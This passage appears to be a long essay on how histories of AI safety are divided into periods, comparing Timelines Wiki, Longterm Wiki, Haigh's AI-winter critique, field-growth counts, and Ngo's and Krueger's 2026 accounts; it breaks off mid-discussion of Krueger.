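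Some of the delay was reasonable. Reorganizing safety research around neural networks in 2012 would have meant relying on the result of one contest, in which AlexNet had shown only that a neural network could classify images very well. Even Cannell, an enthusiast, says it became "increasingly clear (to some)" only in 2016 that larger networks could solve most of the hard problems in perception and control.

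Where people worked probably mattered too. In the early 2010s, most people working full-time on AI safety were at MIRI or Bostrom's institute, and neither trained large networks. By 2020, OpenAI and DeepMind had alignment teams, and the next delay was shorter. OpenAI unveiled GPT-3 in May 2020 and released InstructGPT, a version trained with human feedback to follow instructions, in January 2022.

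The lag therefore can't be corrected by adding a fixed number of years to every technological date. Dates from machine learning are a bad guide to the history of AI safety when machine learning researchers and safety researchers barely overlap, but they improve when the same companies employ both. Schemes like the guide's would therefore be more reliable for the 2020s than for the 2010s.

### Haigh's case against the first AI winter

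Writers who borrow periods from AI's history also rely on that history being accurate. Case's timeline has a first "AI Winter" in the 1970s, when "funding & interest dried up", and a second in the 1990s. Wikipedia dates them to 1974–1980 and 1987–1993. The historian Thomas Haigh (2023) disputes that the first winter happened in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, a column in the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*.

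In the usual account, a 1973 report by the mathematician James Lighthill caused a collapse in British AI funding that then spread abroad. Haigh argues that Britain's Science Research Council commissioned the report to justify cutting off one controversial laboratory, in Edinburgh, and that its effect elsewhere is unclear. American funding tightened because Congress in 1973 barred the Pentagon's research agency, which had paid for much of the country's AI research, from supporting work without a direct military use.

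Haigh then cites the membership of SIGART, the computing society's special interest group for AI. It had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by mid-1978, deep in the supposed winter. Membership of the whole society grew by less than 50% between 1969 and 1978, so AI was growing faster than computer science as a whole. The phrase "artificial intelligence" also became steadily more common in books through the 1970s, according to Google's word counts. Its use had stalled only in the mid-1960s, a period usually remembered as a golden age.

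These figures don't measure money or progress, and Haigh presents them as a first step. A field can attract members while its best laboratories lose grants, and he accepts that those laboratories may have suffered. But the figures do contradict the claim that interest disappeared. Haigh accepts that the later winter happened, and *How the AI Boom Went Bust* traces it to a bubble that burst in the late 1980s.

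Galanos (2023), in *To have done with AI and Internet summer*, objects more generally to dividing AI's history into summers and winters, and wants historians to tell it together with the internet's. Sevilla and colleagues fit a single line to the compute data for 1952 to 2010, a period that includes both winters, but 19 systems in 58 years are too few to reveal a slump.

If the number of people interested in AI nearly tripled in the late 1970s, historians of AI safety can't use the AI winter to explain why people wrote so little about AI risk in those years.

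Haigh also suggests that the mistake arose because the big American contracts went to a few elite laboratories, whose members later gave the keynote speeches and wrote the memoirs, so people came to see a bad decade for those laboratories as a bad decade for AI. Much of the early history of AI safety likewise comes from people at a handful of institutes. Muehlhauser's "major overhaul" of 2011, for example, refers to changes at the Singularity Institute, and a reader would need figures from outside it to know whether anything had changed in the field.

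## The online Timeline of AI safety and the boundary at ChatGPT

*Timeline of AI safety*, on Timelines Wiki, provides evidence from outside any one institute. It has more than 250 entries, from the Golem of Chełm, a clay servant in a seventeenth-century Jewish legend, to May 2025, when the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic warned about unemployment. Issa Rice wrote the first version in 2017, Vipul Naik later expanded it considerably, and Sebastian Sanchez added graphs. The timeline divides the field's past into five periods.

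| Period | The compilers' summary, shortened | What changes at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Until 1950 | Fiction only | (Start of the list) |
| 1950 to 2000 | Scientific speculation as well as fiction | Genre |
| 2000 to 2012 | First organizations, with close ties to transhumanism | Organizations |
| 2013 to 2022 | Mainstreaming, separation from transhumanism | Reputation and beliefs |
| Late 2022 onward | Explosion of AI in the public consciousness | Public attention |

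The timeline uses different criteria for its breaks, starting with genre, switching to organizations in 2000 and ending with public attention. If attention were the criterion throughout, 1984 would be a candidate for a break, because *The Terminator* probably brought the idea of a murderous AI to more people than any earlier entry on the list. 2021 would be a good candidate in a division based only on organizations, since several people left OpenAI around the start of that year and some of them founded Anthropic and the Alignment Research Center.

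The entries don't quite fit the division by genre either. The compilers call the period before 1950 "fictional portrayals only", but they class two of its seven entries, Samuel Butler's 1863 article and John von Neumann's work on automata, as publications instead of fiction.

### What the compilers chose to include

The compilers tried to cover fiction and scientific speculation from before 2000 fully. For 2000 onward, they included mainly commentary that was notable or that changed the discussion in a particular community. They also tried to list the launch of every AI safety organization and most of Open Philanthropy's grants in the area.

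These rules affect what a reader can learn from the number of entries. The list has nine fictional works from before 2000 and only two from after, the films *Ex Machina* (2014) and *I Am Mother* (2019). The number fell because the compilers stopped trying to list every work about dangerous machines, not because novelists and film-makers lost interest in the subject.

In December 2017, Evan Sandhoefner posted a screenshot of the timeline's entries up to 2002, which then filled about a fifth of the page, to show how fast progress on AI safety was accelerating. He may well have been right about the acceleration, but the screenshot is weak evidence for it because many of the later entries are Open Philanthropy grants, the earliest from August 2015.

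The problem is clearer in the most recent years, when the compilers probably fell behind. The list has 28 entries for 2022, 28 for 2023 and only five for 2024. Its last entry about funding is from 15 November 2022, two weeks before the release of ChatGPT, and the compilers warn that recent grants may be missing. If the list were complete, it would mean that funding for AI safety stopped just before the public noticed the subject, and that most activity stopped about a year later.

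### The renaming of 2013

The break between 2012 and 2013 depends heavily on one organization's change of name. The summary of the new period opens with the Singularity Institute renaming itself MIRI and selling the "Singularity" brand to Singularity University. The detailed list has no entry for this change, and its only entry that touches 2012 is for a website updated sometime between 2011 and 2013.

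On 6 December 2012, Singularity University (2012) announced that it had bought the Singularity Summit, an annual conference that the Singularity Institute had founded in 2006. In the institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012), Muehlhauser wrote that the month brought the institute's biggest shift in operations since it founded the conference. The institute had spent 12 years largely on building a movement, and he thought it had done enough of that. The Center for Applied Rationality, by then a separate organization, had taken over the institute's courses on clear thinking.

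The new name followed on 30 January 2013. MIRI (2013) explained that it had agreed to the change when it sold the conference, so that people would stop confusing the institute with the university. That earlier agreement probably explains why Burden and colleagues date the change to 2012. In the institute's market research, researchers had also said they could feel awkward working somewhere with a name that sounded narrow or "partisan". A general name would suit a shift towards technical research. According to the announcement, the mission "remains the same".

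The announcement doesn't mention transhumanism, so the "separation from transhumanism" is the compilers' interpretation. Some readers did dislike what the old name suggested. One commenter on the LessWrong post *Singularity Institute is now Machine Intelligence* wanted a name that wouldn't give newcomers "weird initial associations". Another agreed with much of what the futurist Ray Kurzweil wrote but had never liked the word "Singularity". But dropping the word doesn't show that anyone at the institute had changed their views.

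Funding doesn't separate the periods cleanly either. The compilers name Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, as key funders of the transhumanist period. Thiel seems to have kept giving until 2015. Tallinn gave far more later, including about $5 million to one grants programme in December 2017. His 2021 grants, many of them for AI safety, totalled between $15 million and $20 million.

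"Mainstreaming" is an odd description of what MIRI did in 2013. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* also has a break in that year, but it marks the institute's decision to put less effort into public outreach and more into mathematics. Other people drew the mainstream attention. Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking gave their warnings that autumn and winter, and Bill Gates followed in January 2015. If the criterion is mainstream attention, the break should come a year or two later.

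The compilers also list things they have not yet added, including the move from "friendly AI" to "AI safety" and "AI alignment" as names for the subject, which they describe as "gradual so kind of hard to pin down as an event". By late 2017 Yudkowsky was writing that talk of "Friendly" AI was going out of style where he came from. Marc Bloch's warning about false precision applies here, because the renaming of 2013 has an exact date but affected only one institute, while this change affected the whole field.

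The compilers' own figures offer a rough test of 2013. They counted the results for several search terms on Google Scholar, a search engine for academic work, in May 2021. The annual growth rate between two counts is

g = (N₂ / N₁)^(1/t) − 1

where N₁ is the earlier count, N₂ the later one and t the number of years between them. Results for "artificial intelligence safety" rose from 7,600 for the year 2000 to 26,000 for 2012, so the growth rate was (26,000 / 7,600)^(1/12) − 1, or 10.8% a year. From 2012 to 2019 the count rose to 52,700, which gives (52,700 / 26,000)^(1/7) − 1, or 10.6%. Growth was therefore almost the same on both sides of the break. The count then fell in 2020, so a comparison that ended there would show slower growth after 2012 than before it.

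This is not strong evidence against the break, because the searches were very loose. The search for "friendly artificial intelligence" returned 463 results for 1980, two decades before Yudkowsky wrote about Friendly AI, so it probably picked up works that contain the three words in unrelated places. The figures may reflect academic writing on computers in general more than AI safety.

### How the last period took shape

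When Rice shared the chronology on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion of AI alignment, the yearly highlights on Timelines Wiki ran from 2013 to 2020. The compilers added the boundary at ChatGPT later. One reader asked why the highlights started so late, since the earlier events were arguably more interesting. The compilers had chosen 2013 because they thought enough had started to happen each year by about then. Another reader wanted a matching timeline for near-term safety engineering, which suggests that the chronology covered little of it.

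At that stage, nobody could have defined a period called "2013 to 2022". A later version carried a notice that it offered "focused coverage of the period until November 2022" and would probably miss important developments after that. A bibliography entry for Timelines Wiki preserves this notice. The time since ChatGPT was therefore at first mainly the part that the compilers had not yet covered properly. By April 2024, Timelines Wiki had all five periods.

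The wording shows that parts of the timeline were written at different times. The highlights for 2022 describe ChatGPT's release as raising the profile of AI and AI safety, "with the implications only beginning to unfold", a cautious phrase evidently written soon after the release. The highlights for 2023 call the release "a likely trigger" of an arms race between AI companies, and the summary of the five periods states without qualification that it "triggers" one.

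The timeline illustrates Danto's point about narrative sentences. Its compilers could describe ChatGPT as the start of a race only after seeing what Google, Microsoft and Anthropic did next. But they had found no new evidence about cause and effect when they went from "a likely trigger" to "triggers". The doubt seems to have disappeared when they shortened the story to fit a table.

### What the boundary makes important

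OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and millions of people used it within days. OpenAI had trained it with much the same method as InstructGPT, which came out ten months earlier. Alignment researchers had helped to develop that method.

The boundary therefore marks a change in who was paying attention, and it gives most weight to the 2023 events that involved the public and governments. On 22 March, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed it. A week later, Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* that a six-month pause was not enough and that governments should shut down large training runs worldwide and indefinitely.

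In April the British government set up a Foundation Model Taskforce with £100 million, at first mainly to help the economy benefit from AI. In November the government turned it into the UK AI Safety Institute. The United States announced its own AI Safety Institute on 1 November, the opening day of the summit at Bletchley Park. At the summit, 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed a declaration on AI safety.

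Government action on AI safety changed greatly in 2023. Barack Obama's White House had published reports on AI in October 2016, but no government then had an institute to examine the most advanced AI systems for danger. A historian who divides the past by what governments did would put a boundary in 2023, whether or not ChatGPT caused the change.

The cause is less clear than the summary suggests. The timeline's entry for GPT-4, which OpenAI released on 14 March 2023, calls that model's greater ability "a likely impetus" for the burst of activity in the following weeks, starting with the open letter. The letter names GPT-4. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, before anyone outside the company had used ChatGPT, so something like the letter might have appeared in 2023 even without ChatGPT. ChatGPT surely helped, because millions of people had already learned from it what such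 a system could do.

In a strategy update at the start of 2024, MIRI wrote that developments such as ChatGPT's release seemed to have shifted the "Overton window", the range of opinions people can express without seeming extreme, and that there was much more discussion of extinction. MIRI also returned to outreach, so each of the wiki's two latest period boundaries falls close to a change of direction at MIRI.

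The list of important letters is also incomplete. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The wiki has no entry for the statement. Its only entry for that day is the launch of Apollo Research, which tests AI models.

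### What it makes less important

The wiki's timeline has a column for the type of event, such as a publication or a conference. ChatGPT's release is the first entry labeled "AI advance". The 2020 entry for GPT-3 has no type, and the timeline has no entry for InstructGPT or AlexNet.

Inside the field, though, GPT-3 had already changed what some people expected. In July 2020 the writer Gwern Branwen argued that the evidence increasingly supported scaling, OpenAI's bet that larger networks trained on more data would keep becoming more capable. He thought DeepMind and Google Brain were refusing to accept it. Andy Jones, another commentator, wondered whether GPT-3 would prompt companies like Google and Facebook to start projects a hundred times larger. A historian who divides the past by what researchers expected would have a good case for placing a boundary in 2020.

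According to the summary of the last period, people also came to think it more likely that very advanced AI would arrive soon. But an entry for April and May 2022, before that period began, describes the same shift and connects it with a group of new systems from OpenAI, Google, Salesforce and DeepMind. ChatGPT didn't start this belief, though it may have spread it to more people.

The boundary also draws attention away from the collapse of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, in the same month. The FTX Future Fund, which Bankman-Fried and his colleagues financed, had planned to give away at least $100 million in 2022. By the end of June it had made an estimated 76 grants related to AI, worth about $20 million. Bankman-Fried had also led a $580 million investment round in Anthropic in April. FTX collapsed in November amid allegations of fraud, and on 10 November the fund's whole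 team resigned, warning that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its commitments. Open Philanthropy, the other main funder, paused new funding commitments for work on the long-term future.

For a researcher who had lost a grant, the collapse of FTX may have mattered more that winter than the release of ChatGPT. If the compilers had divided the past by money, as they partly did when they named the key funders of earlier periods, they would still have put a boundary in November 2022. It would separate years of rapidly growing private wealth from a period when the field depended more on one large funder. A reader who sees only the date "late 2022" can't tell whether the boundary marks ChatGPT's release or this change in funding.

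### An era that starts in 2020 and is about 2022

*History of AI Safety*, a page on the Longterm Wiki, uses some of the same terms for different years. The page is not a strong authority. Its table of events, for instance, has Dario and Daniela Amodei leaving OpenAI in 2017, about three years too early. But it is a useful example of how people commonly tell this history.

Four of the page's "five distinct eras" are periods of time, and the fifth is a list of key publications. The "MIRI Era" runs from 2000 to 2015 and the "Deep Learning Revolution" from 2012 to 2020, so they overlap by three years. The name "MIRI Era" is a narrative sentence, since it describes the years from 2000 using a name that nobody used until 2013. The page also has a separate scheme of four phases, which don't overlap.

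The last era, the "Mainstream Era", starts in 2020. The page gives no reason for choosing that year, though GPT-3 is the most likely one. But the era's themes are the "ChatGPT moment", the involvement of governments and companies' promises about safety, all of which date from late 2022 or afterwards. Elsewhere the page says ChatGPT "transformed AI safety from niche to urgent". If so, AI safety was still niche for the first two or three years of this era.

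The scheme can be defended as describing two developments. Researchers could see by 2020 that larger models were rapidly becoming more capable, and the public saw it in 2022. On Timelines Wiki, "mainstreaming" begins in 2013. The word can cover leading AI researchers, technology billionaires, the general public or ministers. Each group took an interest at a different time, so anyone who names a period "mainstream" needs to specify whose attention they mean.

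The page's criterion is easier to see in its six "turning points", none of which is a piece of safety research. Five are AI systems: AlexNet, AlphaGo, GPT-2, GPT-3 and ChatGPT. The sixth is Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google in 2023. Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left to speak about the dangers of AI. Anyone who learned the history from this list would think safety researchers had only reacted to AI systems that other people built.

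### Counting people on either side of 2022

If ChatGPT's release changed the field as well as the public, more people should have started working on AI safety afterwards. In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, Stephen McAleese estimated the number of organizations and full-time-equivalent staff from 2010 to 2025, counting two half-time workers as one.

McAleese found 49 organizations that did non-technical work, such as policy and advocacy, with about 500 full-time staff. His graphs show faster growth from around 2023, which is consistent with a boundary at ChatGPT. But he also found that a straight line fitted the whole period well, which makes a sharp break unlikely. He put the growth rate at about 30% a year, which must be an average, because when the same number of people is added each year, the percentage falls as the total rises.

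For technical research, *Safety Research & Resources*, another page of the Longterm Wiki, gives his totals as about 600 full-time staff at 68 organizations, with growth of 21% a year. This single rate averages the years before and after 2022, so it can't show whether growth changed then. Testing that would require fitting a separate rate to each period, as Sevilla and colleagues did for computing power. Still, the difference between policy and technical work is what one would expect if ChatGPT had mainly changed public attention, because policy work can expand as soon as ministers start asking questions, while technical researchers take years to train.

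The same page puts annual growth in the number of people making AI more capable at 30% to 40%. On these figures, the number of technical safety researchers grew while AI safety was becoming famous, but their share of everyone working in AI fell.

The Longterm Wiki also shows how unreliable such totals can be. *History of AI Safety* gives a total of "several thousand" people in the field in 2024, and *Safety Research & Resources* gives about 1,100 in 2025. The field didn't shrink that much in a year. The smaller total covers full-time staff at organizations that openly call their work "AI safety", and the larger one presumably includes many people outside such organizations.

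McAleese also reports a figure that grew much faster: the number of people who list "AI governance" as an interest on their Google Scholar profiles. In the Effective Altruism Forum version of *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, he writes that he had counted 45 people with this tag in 2022 and that there are now more than 300. Over three years, the number grew at least 6.7 times, or at least 88% a year ((300 / 45)^(1/3) − 1). At 30% a year, the number of non-technical staff would have grown about 2.2 times over the same period.

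Some of the people with the tag must be new to the subject, and many work at universities or companies that McAleese's list of organizations doesn't cover. But a political scientist who had studied technology policy for a decade could also join the count in 2024 by adding the tag to a profile. The tag's faster growth is consistent with people relabelling existing work as well as starting new work.

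### The widening meaning of "safety"

A count of people in AI safety is harder to interpret if the meaning of "safety" has changed. Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, argue that it has. They take the idea of concept creep from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who observed in 2016 that concepts to do with harm tend to expand, "vertically" to milder cases or "horizontally" to new kinds of case. In the 1970s, for example, "bullying" meant deliberate and repeated aggression by children against weaker children. It later expanded vertically to include single or unintended acts, and horizontally to include adults at work and messages online.

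Fearnley and Habli take their starting point from safety science, the discipline behind industrial standards for cars and electronics. In that discipline, a system is safe if it poses no unacceptable risk of harm to people's health, to property or to the environment. The harms are mostly direct and physical, such as burns, broken bones and pollution. Fearnley and Habli argue that "safety" in AI has expanded beyond this, horizontally to cover injustices built into social systems and risks to humanity's existence, and vertically to cover milder harms to mental wellbeing.

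Fearnley and Habli attribute the broader meaning of "safety" mostly to changes in technology. A nuclear power station was a closed system with well-understood ways of failing, but a chatbot talks to millions of people about anything, adapts to each of them and can reinforce their biases. People needed a term for the new harms, and they used the existing word "safety". Fearnley and Habli don't say whether the expansion is good or bad on the whole.

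If safety science is the original meaning, as in Fearnley and Habli's account, then existential risk, the main subject of nearly every scheme from Muehlhauser's onward, is one of the later additions. A historian who starts with the Singularity Institute in 2000 would instead treat existential risk as the original meaning and bias and wellbeing as the additions. Both would find concept creep, but in different directions. Fearnley and Habli acknowledge in a note that they are partly comparing safety in general with AI safety in particular, so their argument is not purely about change over time. Safety engineers and people worried about extinction may have used the same word separately for years before their meanings began to merge.

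A wider meaning of "AI safety" increases the number of people counted as working on it, even if nobody changes jobs. Someone who worked on biased algorithms in 2018 might have called the work ethics or fairness then, and could call it AI safety in 2024. Companies also had a reason to adopt the term. In July 2022, several months before ChatGPT, Adam Scholl proposed the word "safetywashing", modeled on "greenwashing", for companies persuading people that their products and plans are safety-conscious. A commenter replied that people in AI ethics had used the word as early as 2018.

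The same difficulty arises with funding. The two largest Open Philanthropy grants on the wiki are $55 million in 2019 for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy centre at Georgetown University, and $30 million in 2017 for OpenAI. Both organizations did much besides AI safety. If a historian leaves these grants out, funding before ChatGPT looks far smaller and any rise after it looks steeper.

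The growth in numbers after 2022 is good evidence that more people wanted to connect their work with AI safety, but weaker evidence of how much more work they did. This limitation matters less for a boundary that marks public attention, because the popularity of the "AI safety" label is itself a form of attention.

### Proposals for an end

Neither wiki gives an end date for the period that includes ChatGPT. The 2026 post *A Genealogy of AI Safety* proposes one by starting its period of consolidation in 2024. The word "consolidation" fits the new government institutes, which were hiring staff and starting to test models that year, better than it fits OpenAI. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on alignment, left in May 2024 and said publicly that he had lost confidence in the company's commitment to safety.

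If government attention opened the period, losing that attention could close it. A good candidate for the end point in Timelines Wiki is the AI Action Summit, which France hosted in Paris in February 2025 as a successor to the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. Timelines Wiki reports that AI safety advocates saw the Paris summit as a major step backward. The discussion was largely about speeding up AI and winning a race, and the concerns raised were more about jobs, inclusion and the environment than about losing control of AI systems. The delegates did not discuss the first International AI Safety Report, which the 2023 summit had commissioned and which had come out less than two weeks earlier.

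The Timeline records all this without starting a new period. That was sensible in 2025, when it was too early to tell whether one disappointing summit marked the end of governments' interest in catastrophic risk or a brief interruption. It omits the renaming of the two institutes that came out of Bletchley. Britain's became the AI Security Institute a few days after the Paris summit, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. If one institute's decision to drop "Singularity" from its name can help mark the start of a period in 2013, it is at least as reasonable to end a period when two governments drop the word "safety".

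## Two participants' histories from 2026, divided by strategy and by reception

Timelines Wiki treats ChatGPT as an outside event that affected AI safety. Two researchers who were closer to the events published their own histories in 2026. Richard Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and then at OpenAI, divides the past by the strategies that alignment researchers followed. David Krueger, a professor at the AI institute Mila in Quebec, divides it by how other machine learning researchers reacted to the claim that AI might wipe out humanity.

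### Ngo's phases

*What just happened?* (Ngo, 2026), the second of five planned posts, divides the history by strategy, meaning what researchers hoped their work would do for the world and how they argued that it would. Ngo summarizes the field's plan as advancing alignment faster than capabilities (what AI systems can do). His phases follow changes in what people were willing to count as part of that plan.

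| Phase | Typical work | Justification | Events Ngo emphasizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | Mathematics and philosophy of idealized agents, mostly at MIRI | Good scientific theories hold far beyond the cases that inspired them | A 2013 paper on truth in probabilistic logic |
| Prosaic | Plans for aligning AI built by deep learning | Advanced AI may need no new ideas about intelligence | OpenAI's founding (2015), "Concrete Problems" (2016), Christiano's posts (2018 and 2019) |
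| Pragmatic | Larger language models, trained on human feedback | The work should make a good outcome more likely | GPT-3 (2020), WebGPT (2021), ChatGPT (2022) |

The phases overlap, and Ngo doesn't give them exact dates. He thinks the plan hardly guided MIRI's research in the conceptual phase. In 2018, Yudkowsky warned, through a fictional spokesman, against drawing direct links between that research and its uses. The plan became important when effective altruists entered the field, because they tended to justify each piece of research by its likely effects.

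They also brought money, most of which went to groups other than MIRI. Open Philanthropy made its first AI safety grant in 2015. In 2016 it gave MIRI a first grant of $500,000, and around the same time it gave about ten times as much to a new centre under Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of the leading AI textbook. In 2017 it gave $30 million to OpenAI, almost $10 million to university groups and $3.75 million to MIRI, about 9% of the total. Ngo says this funding shaped what people now mean by "AI alignment". If he is right, a historian could use the grants to date the end of the conceptual phase.

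Paul Christiano, who had written papers on agent foundations himself, made most of the public arguments for the change. He called an AI "prosaic" if people could build it without learning anything fundamentally new about intelligence. Some researchers told him nobody could do useful work on alignment before knowing more about what powerful AI would look like. Others, many of them at MIRI, thought aligning a prosaic AI was probably infeasible. Christiano disagreed with both. In 2018 he argued that AI would improve gradually, and in 2019 he described how gradual progress could still end in disaster.

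Ngo calls this only a "partial" paradigm shift. He thinks Christiano's prediction about deep learning has been right so far but didn't give researchers a strategy they could defend.

The name "prosaic AI alignment" is also ambiguous. Christiano seems to have meant the alignment of prosaic AI, but readers can easily take it to mean ordinary methods of alignment. Ngo hopes to align neural networks using agent foundations, which is far from an ordinary method, so whether his research is "prosaic" depends on which meaning is used.

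The pragmatic phase is harder to define. Ngo applies "pragmatic" to a whole group of people who accepted arguments from expected consequences and almost never publicly challenged anyone for misusing them. The phase is difficult to date because this definition depends partly on what people did not say. His "very stylized retelling" in the comments is easier to apply. In it, MIRI worked directly on the hard parts of alignment, as did Christiano before he joined OpenAI. At OpenAI, Christiano did work that he hoped would lead to such research. Amodei then argued for larger language models because they would help work like Christiano's. Each step took researchers further from the original problem, although the reason for each step was still connected with that problem.

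### ChatGPT as partly the field's own product

The most important work in the pragmatic phase was reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare a system's outputs, a second model learns to predict which they prefer, and developers train the system to produce outputs the second model scores highly. Christiano, Geoffrey Irving and Jan Leike saw this as a first step towards supervising systems more capable than people. Alignment researchers first applied it to simple behaviours in toy environments, then to language models, and by January 2022 to InstructGPT.

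Other work at OpenAI had similar justifications. Amodei led the push from GPT-1 to GPT-2 and GPT-3. In 2019 he told the journalist Karen Hao that he wanted a language model strong enough to have a meaningful conversation about human values. In 2021 John Schulman, a co-author of "Concrete Problems", was working on WebGPT, which could browse the internet. Ngo, who joined OpenAI that year, remembers him saying that a model able to look things up would be more honest, and several researchers who cared about alignment joined the project. A researcher on the team described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web". As Ngo understands it, ChatGPT used much of WebGPT's code, along with techniques from InstructGPT.

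Something similar happened at two other companies. Irving moved from OpenAI to DeepMind, where in 2020 he helped start Gopher, the company's first large language model, and later led work on Sparrow, a chatbot trained on human feedback. Anthropic's first paper described building a general language assistant in order to study alignment, and the company held back its chatbot Claude until after ChatGPT was released.

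On Timelines Wiki, ChatGPT's launch opens a period because the public suddenly noticed AI. In Ngo's history, the launch comes late in a phase, as the result of choices safety researchers had been making for several years. Both accounts can be true, because the public can be surprised by something the field helped make. But anyone who treats the launch as an outside shock will look for its effects on AI safety and may not ask what AI safety contributed to it.

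In an earlier talk, Ngo divided the history of the field and of effective altruism into three waves: orientation from about 2005 to 2013, then mobilization, and then a wave in which both began to affect the world on a large scale. He counted the launch of ChatGPT and the collapse of FTX among the signs that the third wave had begun. He later placed the launch at the end of a period instead, because he was dividing the history by strategy rather than scale.

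His description of WebGPT as "the direct predecessor to ChatGPT" is what Danto called a narrative sentence. It fairly describes what became of the project, but Schulman and his colleagues could not have known it in 2021.

Christiano has defended his work on feedback, and Ngo quotes two of his arguments. The first is that ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it only to imitate good conversations. If so, alignment research contributed less to the launch, and the launch is better described as an outside shock.

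Ngo replies with OpenAI's finding that people preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to those of a GPT-3 with 175 billion. He adds that this GPT-3 had already learned from good examples, but in the passage he quotes, OpenAI writes only "GPT-3". If he is wrong, the result shows only that feedback works better than no further training, which Christiano could accept. The researcher Beth Barnes suggests that the small model had probably adapted too closely to its raters. Ngo also mentions an early chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine, trained without human feedback, which gave some wild answers. His case that feedback made chatbots easier to use seems plausible, but this evidence doesn't settle how much ChatGPT depended on feedback.

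Christiano's other argument is about overhang, a stock of possible improvements that nobody has yet made. He argues that if researchers had avoided training on feedback, people would have underestimated AI for longer, and progress would have been slower at first but more abrupt later. Ngo answers that earlier work usually lets people do more later, and that safety researchers used the overhang argument to defend speeding up almost every cause of AI progress. One commenter points out that the argument is about the pace of change once AI is dangerously capable, which could be slower even if AI becomes dangerous sooner.

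Not everyone at the time saw this research as a wrong turn. A commenter recalled that Yudkowsky, the leading figure of the conceptual phase, had praised a paper on training models with feedback. Others clarified that it was a later paper, on summarizing texts, and that he was pleased because its researchers had foreseen that the method would fail under too much pressure and had measured how much it could withstand. Ngo said that this moved him a little towards thinking the work was "a reasonable bet at the time" that looks bad only in hindsight.

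The lessons Ngo wants to draw may affect which events he selects. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power?*, a reply to his series, quotes his list of mistakes he thinks the field is repeating. These include doing alignment research that is very similar to capabilities research, and trusting Anthropic too much, as people had trusted OpenAI. A historian who starts with such a list will tend to find earlier examples of each mistake. The examples may be good, but the historian is likely to leave out events that offer no lesson.

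### Objections to the phases

Wei Dai, a pioneer of digital currency and an early contributor to LessWrong, objected to the first boundary. He pointed out that MIRI had not only tried to understand intelligence but had also planned to build a self-improving Friendly AI, with a small team that might include just one philosopher. Ngo asked for evidence that this was still the plan in 2016. Dai cited statements from around 2013, the lack of any clear retraction until much later, and a former MIRI researcher who had told him that the institute was recruiting for a serious attempt. He added that by 2016 MIRI had mostly moved to the more limited aim of building an AI that would carry out one decisive task.

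Ngo answered that the plan would have "failed gracefully", because MIRI meant to solve the theory before building anything. But he evidently accepted the point, since his second post describes Christiano as steering between two groups that both had reasons to build advanced AI themselves. The boundary can therefore still separate those who put theory first from those who thought they needed powerful systems to experiment on, but not people who wanted to understand AI from people who wanted to build it. Burden and colleagues found it unclear when MIRI gave up its early ambition to create AI, and Dai's evidence suggests this happened after 2013.

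Another commenter offered a simpler explanation of the whole history. Capabilities were much easier to advance than alignment, especially while AI was weak, and telling people how important advanced AI would be was bound to make some of them race towards it. On this view, the field might have ended up in much the same place with a different strategy. Ngo's phases would still describe how researchers justified their work but would explain much less of what happened.

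Ngo generally responds to such arguments by saying that nobody can reliably work out what would have happened otherwise. He says he isn't confident that faster progress has been bad for the world, and that his main concern is how people reasoned. His position is consistent, but it means his evidence has to be mostly about motives, which are harder to document than results.

Sam Marks, who leads research at Anthropic on supervising capable AI systems, doesn't think the distinction between alignment and capabilities divides research naturally, because people who study either will keep running into questions about the other. Ngo's history describes how that distinction gradually eroded. If Marks is right, it was never very clear, and the change was that researchers began to do expensive work on both sides of it. Marks also defends starting with feedback. He argues that researchers need to test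 a simple method first to tell whether a more complicated one adds anything.

Some critics questioned Ngo's high opinion of the conceptual phase. One, who had found the main result in a paper on how programs can cooperate by proving things about one another, said that agent foundations has little connection with the AI that companies are now developing. He called it "only" an extremely fun field of mathematics and philosophy. Another doubted that intelligence is simple enough for theories like those in physics. Ngo replied that people could have said the same before Newton or Darwin, since the greatest theories are simpler than almost anyone expects, but he conceded that not every field turns out to have such simple theories.

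That answer gives a reason to keep trying, but it can't show that agent foundations will apply to neural networks. If agent foundations never applies to them, the change after 2015 was more a move to a different subject than a loss of scientific ambition. A commenter also questioned putting theory before practice, noting that steam engines preceded thermodynamics by over a century. Someone else replied that James Watt's engine had depended on Joseph Black's research on heat. Theory and engineering helped each other in that case, so a historian would struggle to put them in separate periods.

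### Krueger's history of reactions

Krueger watched Geoffrey Hinton's online course on neural networks in late 2012 and concluded that humanlike AI might be only a couple of decades away. In 2013 he began a master's degree at the University of Montreal, where the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio was one of his supervisors. As he recalls in *Diary of a Doomer*, he thought the experts might have good reasons not to worry about extinction, might be looking forward to AI replacing humanity, or might not have really thought about it. He found that most had not. When a colleague asked over drinks what would happen after superhuman AI, Krueger said that it would "eat the earth", and everyone looked at him as if he were crazy.

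*Superintelligence* turned this lack of interest into open dismissal, because researchers felt they had to respond to the book's publicity. Bengio thought the worries came from people reading too much science fiction. He sent his research group an interview in which he had played down these worries, along with an article criticizing the Future of Life Institute's open letter of January 2015. Krueger's answer started an exchange of 66 replies, of which he wrote 21 and Bengio 11. The thread is good evidence of how one laboratory argued, but Krueger and Bengio wrote nearly half of it.

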